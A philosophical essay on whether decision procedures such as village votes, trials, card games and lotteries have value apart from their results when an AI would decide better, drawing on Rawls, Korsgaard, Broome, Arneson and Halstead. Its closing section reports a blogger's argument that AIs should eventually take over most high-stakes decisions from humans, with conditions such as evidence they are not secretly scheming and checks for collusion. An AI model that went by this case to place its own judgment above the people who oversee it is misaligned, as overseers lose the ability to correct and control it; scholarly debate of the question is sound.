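# Procedural value: whether it matters how outcomes come about when an AI would decide better

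## What it means for a process to matter apart from its result

Procedural value is the value a way of deciding has apart from the decisions it produces. Philosophers mostly argue about it in connection with courts, elections and people's choices about their own lives. An AI that decided such matters better than people do would be a hard test of that value, because it would no longer be true that people know best, which is a common reason for letting them decide.

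Suppose the farms in a village share one irrigation channel, and in a dry summer the farmers have to settle who draws water on which days. They meet on three evenings, quarrel about the lower fields, and vote for a schedule. Under it, nobody loses a crop, and no farm carries more than its share of the shortage. In a second village, otherwise just like the first, the water board has handed the decision to an AI. The AI works out exactly the same schedule overnight, and the gates open and close by it. Did the first village have anything worth having that the second one lacked?

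The process, or procedure, consists of who decides, by what steps, and with whose participation. The outcome is the schedule and everything that follows, including the side effects of the meetings. Farmers who have sat through three evenings of argument, for example, may understand their neighbours' fields better and cheat on the schedule less. Because the process causes these benefits, they count as results, and a fair comparison has to give them to the second village too. This would be the case if the AI explained its schedule so clearly that the farmers ended up just as well informed and just as willing to keep to it. The economist Amartya Sen would go further and count the way the schedule came about as part of the outcome, but keeping the two apart is simpler for now.

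Instrumental value is the value something has because of what it leads to. Non-instrumental value is value that is not explained by what the thing leads to, even if it depends on other conditions. People often praise or blame procedures for instrumental reasons. A legislature controlled by a self-serving minority is a bad way to make law, partly because it is unlikely to produce laws that are good for everyone. A court that skips careful and impartial fact-finding will punish innocent people. Lawyers use the term "process values" for the value a procedure might have apart from such effects, and the legal philosopher Robert Summers (1974) argued for these values in *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes*. The example of the two villages is a way to separate them from instrumental value.

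### Valuable for its own sake, but only under conditions

One argument is that a process can have no value apart from its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains derivative value with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The chain ends with something that is just good, and everything earlier in the chain gets its goodness from there. To find out what belongs at the end, G. E. Moore proposed imagining a thing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. A vote on irrigation fails that test, since nobody thinks a show of hands in an otherwise empty universe is worth anything. On this argument, the vote must therefore be a means to something else.

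Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. Philosophers often conflate the two. Once they are separated, a thing can be an end, something people value for its own sake, and still owe its value to its circumstances. Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept the cold out better, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth. Yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold. She says something similar of handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people may value for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, quotes this phrase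 in defending her and adds that usefulness is only one possible condition. Others are rarity, historical significance, and having belonged to a particular person.

A thing's value can depend on a condition without the thing being a means to that condition. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) considers the view that pleasure is good only if the person feeling it is virtuous. On a strict view of intrinsic goodness, which asks whether a universe containing only that pleasure would be good, the pleasure cannot be intrinsically good. A looser view can allow that it is, because it counts whatever share of the world's goodness lies in the pleasure, regardless of what that goodness depends on. Neither view implies that the pleasure is a means of producing virtue.

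Korsgaard's scheme needs one change before it fits procedures. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) points out that valuing a thing "for the sake of something else" is broader than valuing it as an instrument. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. The ring may have effects, such as reminding him of his wife or making him uneasy when he flirts, but they are not the reason he values it, or not the only one. Langton therefore uses "instrumental" only for the value a thing gets from its effects, which allows a thing to get its value from something else without being instrumentally valuable.

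Several defences of democratic procedure attribute this kind of value to it. Destri, in *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism*, holds that a democratic procedure can draw its value from equality or autonomy without being a means to them, because people realise those values in the act of deciding that way. Ziliotti (2020), in *Democracy's Value*, adds that something can have value as part of a valuable whole. Someone who marched on Washington in 1963 contributed to something valuable by being part of it, whether or not the march would have gone ahead without them. The farmers' three evenings might have value in the same way, as part of running their valley together, provided running it together is itself good.

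Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) report in *A Distinction in Value* that Korsgaard and others had attacked the traditional assumption that to value something for its own sake is to value it for its internal properties. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks the standard examples cannot support this attack. One of them, from Shelly Kagan, is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Tucker argues that if the pen is valuable as an end, that is because it was once valuable as an instrument, and it was valuable as an instrument because something else was good. Since "because" is transitive, the pen has its value because something else has value, but value as an end does not derive from the value of another thing. Tucker applies the same argument to two other accounts of value as an end, one based on what it is fitting to care about for its own sake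 and the other on what contributes directly to the value of the world. In each case, Tucker concludes that the pen has only sentimental value.

If Tucker is right, the damage to process value is smaller than it looks. The argument is about what counts as an end, and Rudolph's ring does not become a tool by failing to count as one. A procedure that gets its value from the value of equality would fail Tucker's test but would still have value that its results do not explain, which is all that "non-instrumental" requires. The ring is a better model for this than the pen, because the pen's value comes from what it once helped to bring about, which is close to instrumental value.

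If the value of a process can be conditional, as Korsgaard's point allows, results may be among its conditions. Perhaps the farmers' self-rule is worth something only as long as they manage tolerably well, and a village that repeatedly votes itself into ruin gains nothing from having voted. Self-rule then keeps its value even if an AI would manage better, since the farmers still manage tolerably well. But perhaps their self-rule is worth something only as long as nobody else would do the job better. In that case, the arrival of the AI removes the value, even though that value was never instrumental. The distinction between conditional and instrumental value does not settle which condition is right, so anyone who defends a process has to specify the condition.

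Defenders also disagree about where the value lies. Some find it in choice, the idea that a person's life should reflect her own taste and judgement. Others find it in equal standing, so that nobody in the village has to live as anyone's inferior, or in equal say, meaning that each farmer's vote counts the same. Others value being heard. Even without a vote, the man with the lower field can put his case to whoever decides and get reasons back. Still others value achievement, because a good schedule is something the farmers did and can be proud of. Choice and achievement are mostly about what makes a life or a community go well, whereas equal standing, equal say and being heard are largely about what people owe one another. Korsgaard drew her distinctions for goodness and put the justice of institutions in a different category, so applying them to an equal vote stretches them somewhat. This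 seems harmless, because one can also ask whether a just procedure is just because of its effects.

### The reliable-AI assumption

Ordinary unease about decisions by AI mixes doubts about accuracy with objections to the process. A farmer who dislikes the AI's schedule may say that it ignores how quickly the lower field dries out. That is a doubt about accuracy, and better data would answer it. He may also say that nobody asked him, which could mean two things. He may mean that he knows something the AI does not, which is again a doubt about accuracy, or that someone owed him a hearing even if nothing he said would have changed the schedule. Only the last complaint is about the process, and as long as the AI might be wrong, we can't tell how much of his objection it accounts for.

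The reliable-AI assumption is therefore that, for the decisions under discussion, an AI reaches better results by a stated standard than the people concerned would reach without it. The AI may make occasional mistakes, but people could not identify them in advance well enough to do better by stepping in. The assumption also rules out sabotage, capture by the water board's friends, and slow drift away from the AI's purpose, insofar as these would lead to worse results. It concerns only what is true in the imagined case. Whether anyone could establish that it holds for a real system is a separate question, and open to serious doubt.

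Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which a person could have any experiences she liked. He argued that people would refuse it because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. But the tank removes the results as well as the doing, because the great novel she seems to be writing does not exist. So Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result the person would have produced. This is very close to the case of the second village. He said little about it, except that the most disturbing thing about all such machines was "their living of our lives for us". That is an intuition, and he did not claim to have explained it.

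Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989 and gave two pieces of advice about method that also apply here. First, the case is meant to isolate one question, so whether anyone could build the machine is irrelevant. Second, the case is meant to test the theory that only experiences matter, so people who already hold that theory should not use it to decide their answer. Likewise, someone who reasons that the AI should decide because only crops matter has not yet considered the example itself. People may also err in the opposite direction if they agree to suppose that the AI is reliable, continue to half-doubt it, and mistake that doubt for a concern about process, which no stipulation can entirely prevent.

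The two villages had equal results, which is enough to test whether the process matters at all. If the AI's schedule is better, the question is also whether the process matters enough to justify a worse result, since keeping the meetings means a worse schedule and somebody may lose a crop. Nozick takes the same step with happiness. He says most people would prefer a life that grows happier to one that grows less happy, given the same total, and would also give up some of the total to have it. He concludes that the direction of a life has a weight of its own "beyond breaking ties". A process might have value but only enough to decide between equally good results.

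Whether an AI decides better depends on the standard, and there are two quite different kinds. Suppose one of the farmers wants to keep his grandfather's cherry trees alive, although barley would earn him more. An AI that decides better *by his own preferences* finds the watering plan that saves the cherries, perhaps one he would never have thought of. An AI that decides better *by an independent standard*, such as income or the valley's total harvest, may let the trees die. Someone could object that the second AI simply used the wrong standard, but that objection doesn't apply to the first. The preferences must be about outcomes. If the farmer also wants to make the decision himself, no AI can satisfy that wish by deciding for him, and counting it would make the process part of the result. Applying the first standard to a whole village is harder because its members want different things,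 so someone must first say how to combine their wishes. The difficulty with an independent standard is that it presupposes a right answer apart from the procedure, and the political philosopher John Rawls described cases in which there is none.

The AI's role also matters. It may be an adviser, whose recommended schedule takes effect only if the farmers act on it; a decider, whose schedule takes effect unless they overrule it; or a decider they cannot overrule. These roles differ little for farmers who care only about results and accept the assumption that the AI would decide better. They would always take its advice and never overrule it, since overruling it would on average make things worse. Giving up the power to overrule would then lose them no water or crops, and might prevent an occasional blunder. So any reason they have for keeping that power must come from the process.

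Which complaint applies depends on whether the AI decides or advises. The complaint that the farmers live under a power they do not control is strongest when they cannot overrule the AI, and fairly weak when it only advises them. The complaint that the good schedule is no longer their own work may apply to an adviser too, if the village copies out its advice every June. The farmers can also keep the right to vote the schedule down but become less able to use it well, once the last of them who understood the channel has died.

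## Whether there is a right answer apart from the procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether an independent standard for a just result exists and whether any procedure is sure to meet it. His examples are cutting a cake, trying a defendant, and gambling.

### The cake and the trial

Several people want to share a cake equally. If one of them cuts it and takes the last piece, he will make the slices equal, because otherwise the others would leave him the smallest. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. Everyone knows beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure is certain to produce it. An AI could improve on the result only if, say, the cutter had a shaky hand or did not care how much cake he got. A machine that weighed the slices would then do better. People would need some proof that the machine was accurate, whereas anyone can see why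 the procedure works. But that is a practical advantage, and nothing in the example suggests that the procedure has value apart from the equal slices. Rawls thought such cases rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. No feasible set of rules guarantees that result, so Rawls calls the trial a case of imperfect procedural justice. Here "an AI decides better" means that its verdicts are correct more often.

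Suppose 1,000 people stand trial, of whom 800 are guilty and 200 are innocent. A court that is right 90% of the time in each group frees 80 of the guilty and convicts 20 of the innocent. An AI that is right 99% of the time in each group frees 8 of the guilty and convicts 2 of the innocent, so both kinds of mistake become rarer and the total falls from 100 to 10. The comparison would be harder if one kind of mistake became more common. An AI that freed none of the guilty but convicted 30 of the innocent would make 30 mistakes to the court's 100, and many people would still prefer the court. The reliable-AI assumption therefore needs a standard for weighing one kind of mistake against the other.

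Do the 2 have a complaint that the 20 did not? All of them are in prison for something they did not do, so they can all complain about the verdict. Rawls calls such a verdict a miscarriage of justice and says the injustice "springs from no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances.

But the AI and the court may make their mistakes about different people. Suppose Ruth is one of the 2 innocent people the AI convicts, and the court would have acquitted her. She can truthfully say that she is in prison because of the switch to the AI. But almost any reform of the rules of evidence will occasionally convict someone whom the old rules would have saved. Before the trials nobody knew who would be unlucky, and an innocent defendant would have preferred a 1% risk of conviction to a 10% risk. If that is the right view, Ruth has no complaint about the switch. The 20 innocent people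 the court convicts may even have a better complaint than hers, provided the AI was available when they were tried. Whoever kept the court despite having that option knew that it would convict about 18 more innocent people per thousand defendants than the AI would, so it is hard to maintain that no human is at fault.

Ruth may also object that no human listened to her. Perhaps the state owes defendants a hearing for reasons other than accuracy. If so, it owes one to all 1,000 of them, and the 792 guilty people whom the AI convicts can make the same objection. Ruth's wrongful conviction makes her objection more sympathetic, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Rawls allows for such demands when he writes that trial procedures should advance the search for truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law".

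### When there is nothing to be better at

Four friends play cards with £50 each, and one of them leaves with all £200. There is no independent standard for how much each should have ended up with. The result is fair, or at least not unfair, because it came from a series of fair bets. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. His fair bets have an expected gain of zero, and the players make them voluntarily and without cheating.

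An AI could shuffle the cards more evenly or catch a cheat, and the game would be fairer for it. It could not bring the players closer to the right result, because no result is right apart from the game. If the AI skipped the game and handed out the £200 in a way the game might have done, Rawls would not count the division as fair. Almost any division of the money could have come from fair bets, so if that were enough to make a division fair, almost any division would be fair. The fairness of a pure procedure carries over to the result only if the players actually go through it.

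A more ingenious AI might predict what each friend would have staked, deal the cards in a simulation, and pay out accordingly. Everyone would have the same chances as in the real game. But nobody would have placed a bet, and a man who lost £50 could object that he never agreed to risk it.

The AI might also give the money to whichever friend needs it most. That could well be a better use of the £200, but it would not make the AI a better judge of who won at cards. In a pure case there is no right answer about what is just, but one result can still be better than another in some other way.

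Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income and wealth as a matter of pure procedural justice. If a society's basic institutions are just, the distribution they lead to is just too, at least within a certain range. One practical advantage, he says, is that nobody has to keep track of the endlessly varied circumstances of particular people. An AI might be able to do that, so this advantage could shrink. His other reason, that what people are entitled to depends on what they have done under the public rules, would remain. So if someone asks in the abstract how best to divide a stock of goods among people with known desires, there is "simply no answer to this question", and better data would not supply one. A utilitarian disagrees, because she thinks the best distribution is always the one that produces the greatest balance of satisfaction. In her view all social institutions are like the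 trial, and an AI could in principle be better at any decision they make.

### Lotteries and slight differences

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Iris and Tom, who have equal claims to it. Tossing a coin seems fair. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asks when, if ever, fairness requires a random choice, and argues that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. This example shows why, because if Iris and Tom would benefit equally, the total benefit is the same whether the doctor tosses a coin or gives the drug to the patient she likes better.

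Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, summarises Broome's theory that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to their relative strength. A claim is something owed to the person, so not every reason for giving Iris the drug is a claim of hers. The theory is also purely comparative. As *Treating Broome Fairly* points out, equal claims require equal treatment, and people who all get the same tiny amount, or nothing, are treated equally. Pouring the drug away would therefore be perfectly fair to Iris and Tom, though it would be a terrible waste.

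Tom and Iris cannot share a single dose, so Broome's theory substitutes a lottery that divides the chance of getting it in proportion to their claims. This case differs slightly from the card game because it has an independent standard, though neither possible result meets it. That standard does not favour either patient, so an AI could not be better at picking between them. If it deliberated and chose Tom, Iris would have had no chance of getting the dose, and telling her that she might have lost a coin toss anyway would not help.

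However, the AI could be better at measuring claims. Suppose it finds that the two claims, which the doctors had treated as equal, stand at 51 to 49 in Iris's favour. Someone who thinks lotteries are only for breaking ties should now give her the drug outright. With fine enough measurement, there would be hardly any ties left, and lotteries would almost disappear. Tom would go from an even chance to none because of a difference nobody had noticed. On Broome's theory, the hospital should still hold a lottery, with odds of 51 to 49, and Tom's chance would fall by one percentage point.

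One objection to weighted lotteries is that nobody could work out the weights. A reliable AI would weaken that objection, but only if claims have exact strengths, and they may not. Perhaps Iris's and Tom's claims are roughly equal and there is no further fact about which is stronger, in which case weights of 51 to 49 are falsely precise. The AI may also be measuring something other than the strength of their claims. If it predicts that Iris would live a few weeks longer with the drug than Tom would, that is a reason to prefer her, but it does not follow that the hospital owes her more.

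Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. When the difference between outcomes is slight, there is much less good to weigh against fairness. Suppose the drug would give Iris 51 more months of life or Tom 49, and their claims are in the same proportion. Giving it to Iris produces 51 months. The weighted lottery produces 50.02 months on average (0.51 × 51 + 0.49 × 49), about one month less, and gives Tom nearly an even chance. If the figures were 90 and 10, the lottery would produce 8 fewer months on average than giving the drug to Iris and would give Tom only a 10% chance, so the case for skipping it would be much stronger. A small difference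 that only an AI can detect therefore seems a poor reason to give up the lottery.

### Several acceptable answers

Lawmaking mixes the two kinds of case. Rawls thinks justice rules out many laws but often leaves a range of acceptable ones. A law within the range is just if a legislature has in fact enacted it as a just constitution allows. He calls this quasi-pure procedural justice.

Suppose the irrigation schedule must not let one farm lose its crop while another has water to spare, and that six of the fifty possible schedules meet this condition. An AI could check the six and might discover that one would ruin the lower field in a hot August. None of the other five would be more just than the rest, so the village would choose among them by vote. An AI that picked one of the five on its own would not give the village a more just schedule.

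How much this leaves for people to decide depends on why the range is so wide. It is wide partly because people know too little. Rawls holds that economic policy should do as much as possible for the long-term prospects of the worst off, but working out which policy does so usually takes "more information than we can expect to have". Often the best anyone can say of a law is that it is not clearly unjust. A reliable AI would know more, and some laws that had looked acceptable would turn out to be unjust. The rest of the range would remain however much information we had, because the principles of justice allow any of the options in it. Rawls does not regard this as a defect in his theory.

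Nobody knows how large each part is, and people with different politics disagree about where the range lies. Even within that range, an AI might choose better by some standard other than justice. For example, one of the five schedules may yield more barley than the others. If the village still has a right to choose a different one, the reason cannot only be that all five are equally just.

### Spreading mistakes fairly

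Lenders and public agencies already use predictions to decide whom to help or turn down. Such systems are usually imperfect procedures, because there is some fact that they are trying to get right and sometimes miss. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, offer a step-by-step method for choosing a statistical measure of fairness for such a system. They base it on a principle called fair equality of chances, which is about how a procedure's mistakes fall on different social groups. People who are equally deserving should have the same expected benefit, whichever group they belong to:

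E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′)

Here J is whatever justifies getting the benefit, U is the benefit, and G is the person's group, such as race or sex. The equation has to hold for every value of J and every pair of groups. In a trial, J is guilt or innocence and U depends on the verdict, so innocent people from different groups should face the same risk of conviction. Satisfying the equation is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A court that decided every case by tossing a coin would satisfy it and convict about 100 of the 200 innocent defendants.

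The principle gives Ruth a possible complaint that the 20 innocent people convicted by the court do not have. Suppose her town has an upper and a lower part, which people treat as important social groups, and 100 of the innocent defendants come from each. The court convicts 10 from each part. The AI convicts 2 people, both from the lower town. Over thousands of trials, innocent people from the lower town run a 2% risk of conviction and those from the upper town run none, so the difference is not an accident. The AI has made everyone safer, but it has violated a principle that the court satisfied.

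She would be unwise to ask for the court back, since her risk there was 10%. But she might ask for a different AI that convicted 3 innocent people in 200, with a risk of 1.5% in each part of town. That AI would be fairer by this principle, but it would convict one more innocent person. The reliable-AI assumption does not settle whether the town should switch, because both AIs are far more accurate than the court.

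Giving people from both parts of the town the same risk of error can conflict with other measures of fairness, such as whether a guilty verdict is equally trustworthy for both. Suppose that 500 of the guilty defendants come from the upper town and 300 from the lower. If the court is right 90% of the time about guilty and innocent alike in both parts, 97.8% of the people it convicts from the upper town are guilty, compared with 96.4% from the lower, because the lower town has fewer guilty defendants for the same number of innocent ones. Apart from special cases, an imperfect procedure cannot equalise both the risk of error and the trustworthiness of its verdicts when the groups differ in this way. The choice of measure matters less as mistakes become rarer. With an AI that was right 99% of the time in both parts, the figures would be 99.8% and 99.7%.

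Sune Holm interpreted a class of statistical fairness measures as applications of Broome's principle. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi reply that the principle requires equal chances for the actual individuals, while the measures require only equal risks for groups.

The same point weakens the earlier argument that Ruth had only a 1% risk. Many AI systems always reach the same verdict on the same evidence. If a pattern in phone records makes such a system convict, and Ruth's records show that pattern, her conviction was certain from the start. The 1% described what people could know beforehand. That may be good enough for choosing between the AI and the court, since nobody could know whose records would show the pattern. But Ruth never had a 99% chance of acquittal in the sense that Tom had a chance of getting the drug.

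### Treating like cases alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that accurate algorithms can be unjust as procedures. They start from the widely shared idea that a just procedure treats like cases alike. Their main example is an American mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts very accurately who will repay a loan. The algorithm gives the same answer to applicants with the same risk of default, so it may seem to treat like cases alike.

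One loan applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because there was no affordable, reliable childcare near her home or work. Another applicant has the same risk of default but has suffered no comparable injustice. The algorithm treats them alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the two differ in the way that matters, because unjust social conditions explain only the mother's risk, and that the lender should therefore consider offering her more lenient terms.

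Hiding race and sex from the algorithm does not solve the problem, since other data, even a neighbourhood's average temperature, can stand in for them. American lenders once refused loans in many Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and those neighbourhoods tend to be hotter today because they have more heat-radiating pavement and fewer trees. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want the people who use the algorithm to look into such background facts before acting on its output. They think someone who skips this step is negligent, even if she reaches the right belief about how to treat the applicant.

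If "better" means better at predicting repayment, assuming a reliable AI does not weaken the argument, because the example already supposes that the predictions are highly accurate. The lender's mistake is to ask who will repay instead of who ought to get a loan and on what terms.

Suppose instead that the AI reliably answers this second question and offers the mother whatever terms justice requires, given her history. A decider that always got this right would treat like cases alike, since two people who were alike in every morally relevant way would be due the same terms and would get them. It would satisfy fair equality of chances for the same reason. An AI that made a few mistakes would sometimes treat like cases differently, but less often than a loan officer who made more. So most of the like-cases argument seems to be about using the wrong standard, and it loses its force once the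 standard is right. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach partly allow for this in a footnote, where they assume that only humans can do the necessary moral deliberation, at least until there is a trustworthy general AI with the right values, which in 2021 they considered a distant prospect.

Their charge of negligence is harder to apply here. They direct it mainly at people who jump to conclusions from very uncertain evidence, and a loan officer with excellent evidence that the AI gets these cases right is not doing that. She may have deliberated when she decided to rely on it. But they also think that something is lost when the people affected cannot examine the reasons for a decision, even if its result is just. A single mother who gets the right terms might still object to getting no explanation, although the lender has treated her exactly as it treats everyone else in her position.

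## The view that procedures matter only for their results

On an instrumental view, a single mother who gets the right loan terms without an explanation has lost something only if the explanation would have done some good, such as helping her plan or exposing a mistake in the next person's case. Philosophers have developed this view most fully for politics. Instrumentalists about democracy hold that a political procedure can be justified only by the quality of its results. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) calls any political regime "a tool", which we should judge entirely by the consequences of setting it up and keeping it, compared with the available alternatives. He still supports democracy because he thinks it does better than its rivals in most modern conditions.

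### Power over other people

The argument starts from the fact that a vote gives a person some power over others. Suppose 40 farmers share the irrigation channel and each has one vote. Each farmer has a fortieth of the say over his own water and over each neighbour's, and his neighbours have the other thirty-nine fortieths of the say over his. The farmers are mostly governing one another, though people call this self-government. The philosopher David Estlund, who opposes rule by experts, agrees that democracy is "a particular pattern of subjection" to other people and not freedom from it. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, says he can point to any fellow citizen and ask who gave that person a tiny share of power over him.

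Arneson next argues that nobody has a basic right to power over others, meaning a right that does not depend on the good it does. He illustrates this with five strangers stranded high on a mountain, who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced guides and two are novices. The novices propose that all five should have an equal say, since the decisions affect them all equally. Arneson sides with the guides, because he thinks nobody can insist on taking part in a decision if their involvement makes the decision worse and does serious, avoidable harm to others.

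He then varies the example to test whether the high stakes obscured a weak right to a say. He still finds no such right if the slope is gentle and a wrong turn means only broken bones or another freezing night, or if the mountain is so tall that the five will spend their whole lives climbing down it. I suspect many readers will be less sure about the second case. Arneson thinks that any remaining discomfort comes from living at close quarters with one's superiors, which people ruled by a distant government don't have to do.

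If nobody has a basic right to power, it should go wherever it produces the best results, with everyone's rights and interests considered impartially. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2004) begins with a line from a Brecht play, that things belong to people who are good for them, and on the instrumental view those things include power.

One gap in the argument is that people without a right to the whole of something may still have a right to an equal share or an equal chance. Neither Iris nor Tom had a right to the hospital's single dose, yet fairness seemed to require a lottery. Arneson accepts that tossing a coin can be a fair procedure in such cases, even if it leads to somewhat worse results, but denies that this makes voting a fair procedure. The dose benefited whoever got it, while a share of power is mainly a way of affecting other people, so the novices' wish for a share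 is a weaker claim than Tom's wish to live. This reply is good if power matters only for what people do with it, but much less convincing to anyone who thinks that having less power than one's neighbours is itself a loss.

Superior knowledge does not give anyone a right to rule either. Arneson points out that experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off, because voting may encourage public spirit and willingness to cooperate. The same applies to an AI. If the reliable-AI assumption covers only the wording of laws, an instrumentalist does not yet know enough to prefer the AI, because he also needs to know what happens to the farmers once they stop meeting.

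But if the results are better overall, Arneson thinks people may have a duty to obey. If a boat sinks off a crowded beach and only the few sunbathers with lifeguard training can organise a rescue, the others have to follow their orders, because efforts that get in the way do not fulfil the duty to help. Similarly, people have a duty to support a government that protects the vulnerable from violence. If only an undemocratic government could do that, which Arneson calls a "big if", they would have to support it.

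### Equal respect and competent voters

Many people think that denying someone a vote is disrespectful whatever the results. An instrumentalist can agree that the village owes equal respect to the farmer with the lower field, but deny that this requires giving him a vote. Giving his crops the same weight as everyone else's might be enough, and a vote shows him little respect if his neighbours regularly use theirs to leave his field dry.

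Steven Wall, another instrumentalist, has argued for plural voting, a system that gives some citizens more votes than others. Li (2022) treats this as a challenge to the idea that equal moral standing supports equal suffrage. Li replies that people have an interest in being equal authors of their political community, and that this interest is part of what equal citizenship means. According to the summary *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, Arneson answered a related appeal to equality in earlier work by saying that people may be equal in some ways but differ greatly in political skill and in their motivation to work out what justice requires.

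Both sides can accept that people differ in this way, but they disagree about whether the differences should affect who has a vote. In the mountain example, it is easy to think they should, because everyone wants to get down alive. But where people disagree about what they want from a government, a ruler may be skilled at achieving the wrong goals.

Arneson also sees this difficulty in choosing rulers for an epistocracy, which is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. A test of political knowledge would find people who are good at pursuing goals, but nobody knows how to write a neutral test that finds people with good goals. If we stipulate that an AI is reliable by a moral standard, we are already assuming that it has good goals.

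Brennan has a different reason for restricting the vote. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being Muslim. He thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of their verdicts, even a correct one. From this he derives a competence principle, under which nobody may forcibly take away people's life, liberty or property, or significantly alter their prospects, on the basis of a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. Elections lead to decisions with these effects, so he concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters.

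Brennan often sides with the instrumentalists, but this principle is partly about process. A defendant whose jury tossed a coin can complain even if the verdict was correct. Brennan argues that careless decisions expose people to undue risk, so his justification still depends on the results a decision risks, though not on its actual results.

Brennan's principle gives only limited support to letting an AI decide. Voters can be competent without being the best available decision-makers, just as a surgeon does not become incompetent when a better one moves to town. Treating every avoidable risk as undue would make every human electorate incompetent once a reliable AI arrived. It would also turn Brennan's minimum standard into a demand for the best, which his jury examples do not support. He thinks only that restricting the vote, though open to reasonable objections and possibly unjust, would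 be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

### How much injustice is a fair procedure worth?

Someone can reject instrumentalism and still have to take results very seriously. Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, argues that almost all democratic theorists are in this position. Many of them value equal votes for their own sake and would accept mildly unjust laws to keep them, but not severe injustice, such as a majority violating a minority's basic rights. In effect, they accept a principle Halstead calls high stakes instrumentalism. If every procedure in one set would produce severe injustice, and none in another set would, we ought to use one from the second set, whether or not it is democratic.

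Theorists tend to treat this as an exception for emergencies. Halstead thinks it applies to most areas of policy, because every existing democracy routinely commits severe injustices. His examples are drugs, war, climate change, factory farming, foreign aid and immigration. In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carried a sentence of three to thirty years. He cites estimates that ecstasy causes acute harm about once in 10,000 exposures and horse riding about once in 350. In 2010, American prisons and jails held about 560,000 people for non-violent drug offences.

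A defender of democracy might blame lobbyists or bad voting systems for such policies. To test this, Halstead asks whether the policies would change if a large majority opposed them, and he thinks they would. Since the public mostly supports them, other democratic procedures would probably lead to the same errors.

Some of his examples are more controversial than he suggests. He says that most reasonable moral theories condemn today's immigration controls as severely unjust, but many thoughtful people would deny that. Proceduralists have a reason to dispute his list, because the more policies count as severe injustices, the less there is for a fair procedure to decide. But they would have to dispute nearly all of it to show that severe injustice is as rare as they seem to assume.

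Even if Halstead is right about the errors, other decision-makers might do no better. He doesn't defend the claim that better undemocratic procedures exist, and says he is unsure whether it is true. Assuming a reliable AI could support that claim, provided the AI avoids severe injustices and doesn't just decide better on average. Even a philosopher who thought equal votes had great value in themselves would then have to accept that the AI should decide wherever voters would otherwise commit a severe injustice.

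However, this might not happen often. Suppose the farmers are about to vote for a schedule that would ruin the two poorest farms. If an AI adviser warns them and they change their minds, a democratic procedure has avoided the injustice, and Halstead's principle gives no reason to take the vote away. If they ignore the warning, the principle may require someone to overrule them, but it could be enough for the AI to block that one schedule and let them choose another. Halstead would count this as undemocratic, as he does judicial review, where courts strike down laws, but it would still leave the farmers most of their decisions. A pure instrumentalist would let the AI pick the schedule every time, even if the farmers' choice was only slightly worse.

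### Extending the argument to AI

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the argument much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where he had been a visiting scholar. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He wants them to keep reflecting on morality, since AIs that locked in our present values would also lock in our moral mistakes.

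He sets six conditions. First, there must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, which might come from good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from research into their inner workings. They also need a real aptitude for moral philosophy, a willingness to revise their values, and preferences stable enough to change only for good reasons. They must be far more intelligent than we are before they take over most decisions. Finally, they should prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and go through a period in which people make high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

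Other safeguards are meant to stop people from using the handover to seize power. Governments might build the AIs through an international project, or require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan while investigators check for collusion. If the handover comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would ideally like a legal process for taking power back. An instrumentalist can value the power to overrule an AI as insurance against being wrong about its reliability. The farmers who cared only about results had no use for that power because they knew their AI was reliable.

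He gives several replies to the worry that the handover would disenfranchise humans. We already elect representatives instead of deciding everything ourselves, and we don't let children vote. People could keep control of the solar system while AIs managed the rest of the universe. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, but leaves the question open. Most importantly, he expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and thinks human voters might neglect the suffering of these minds on an enormous scale. He says the handover would be worth it if it benefited billions of beings for every person who lost a vote.

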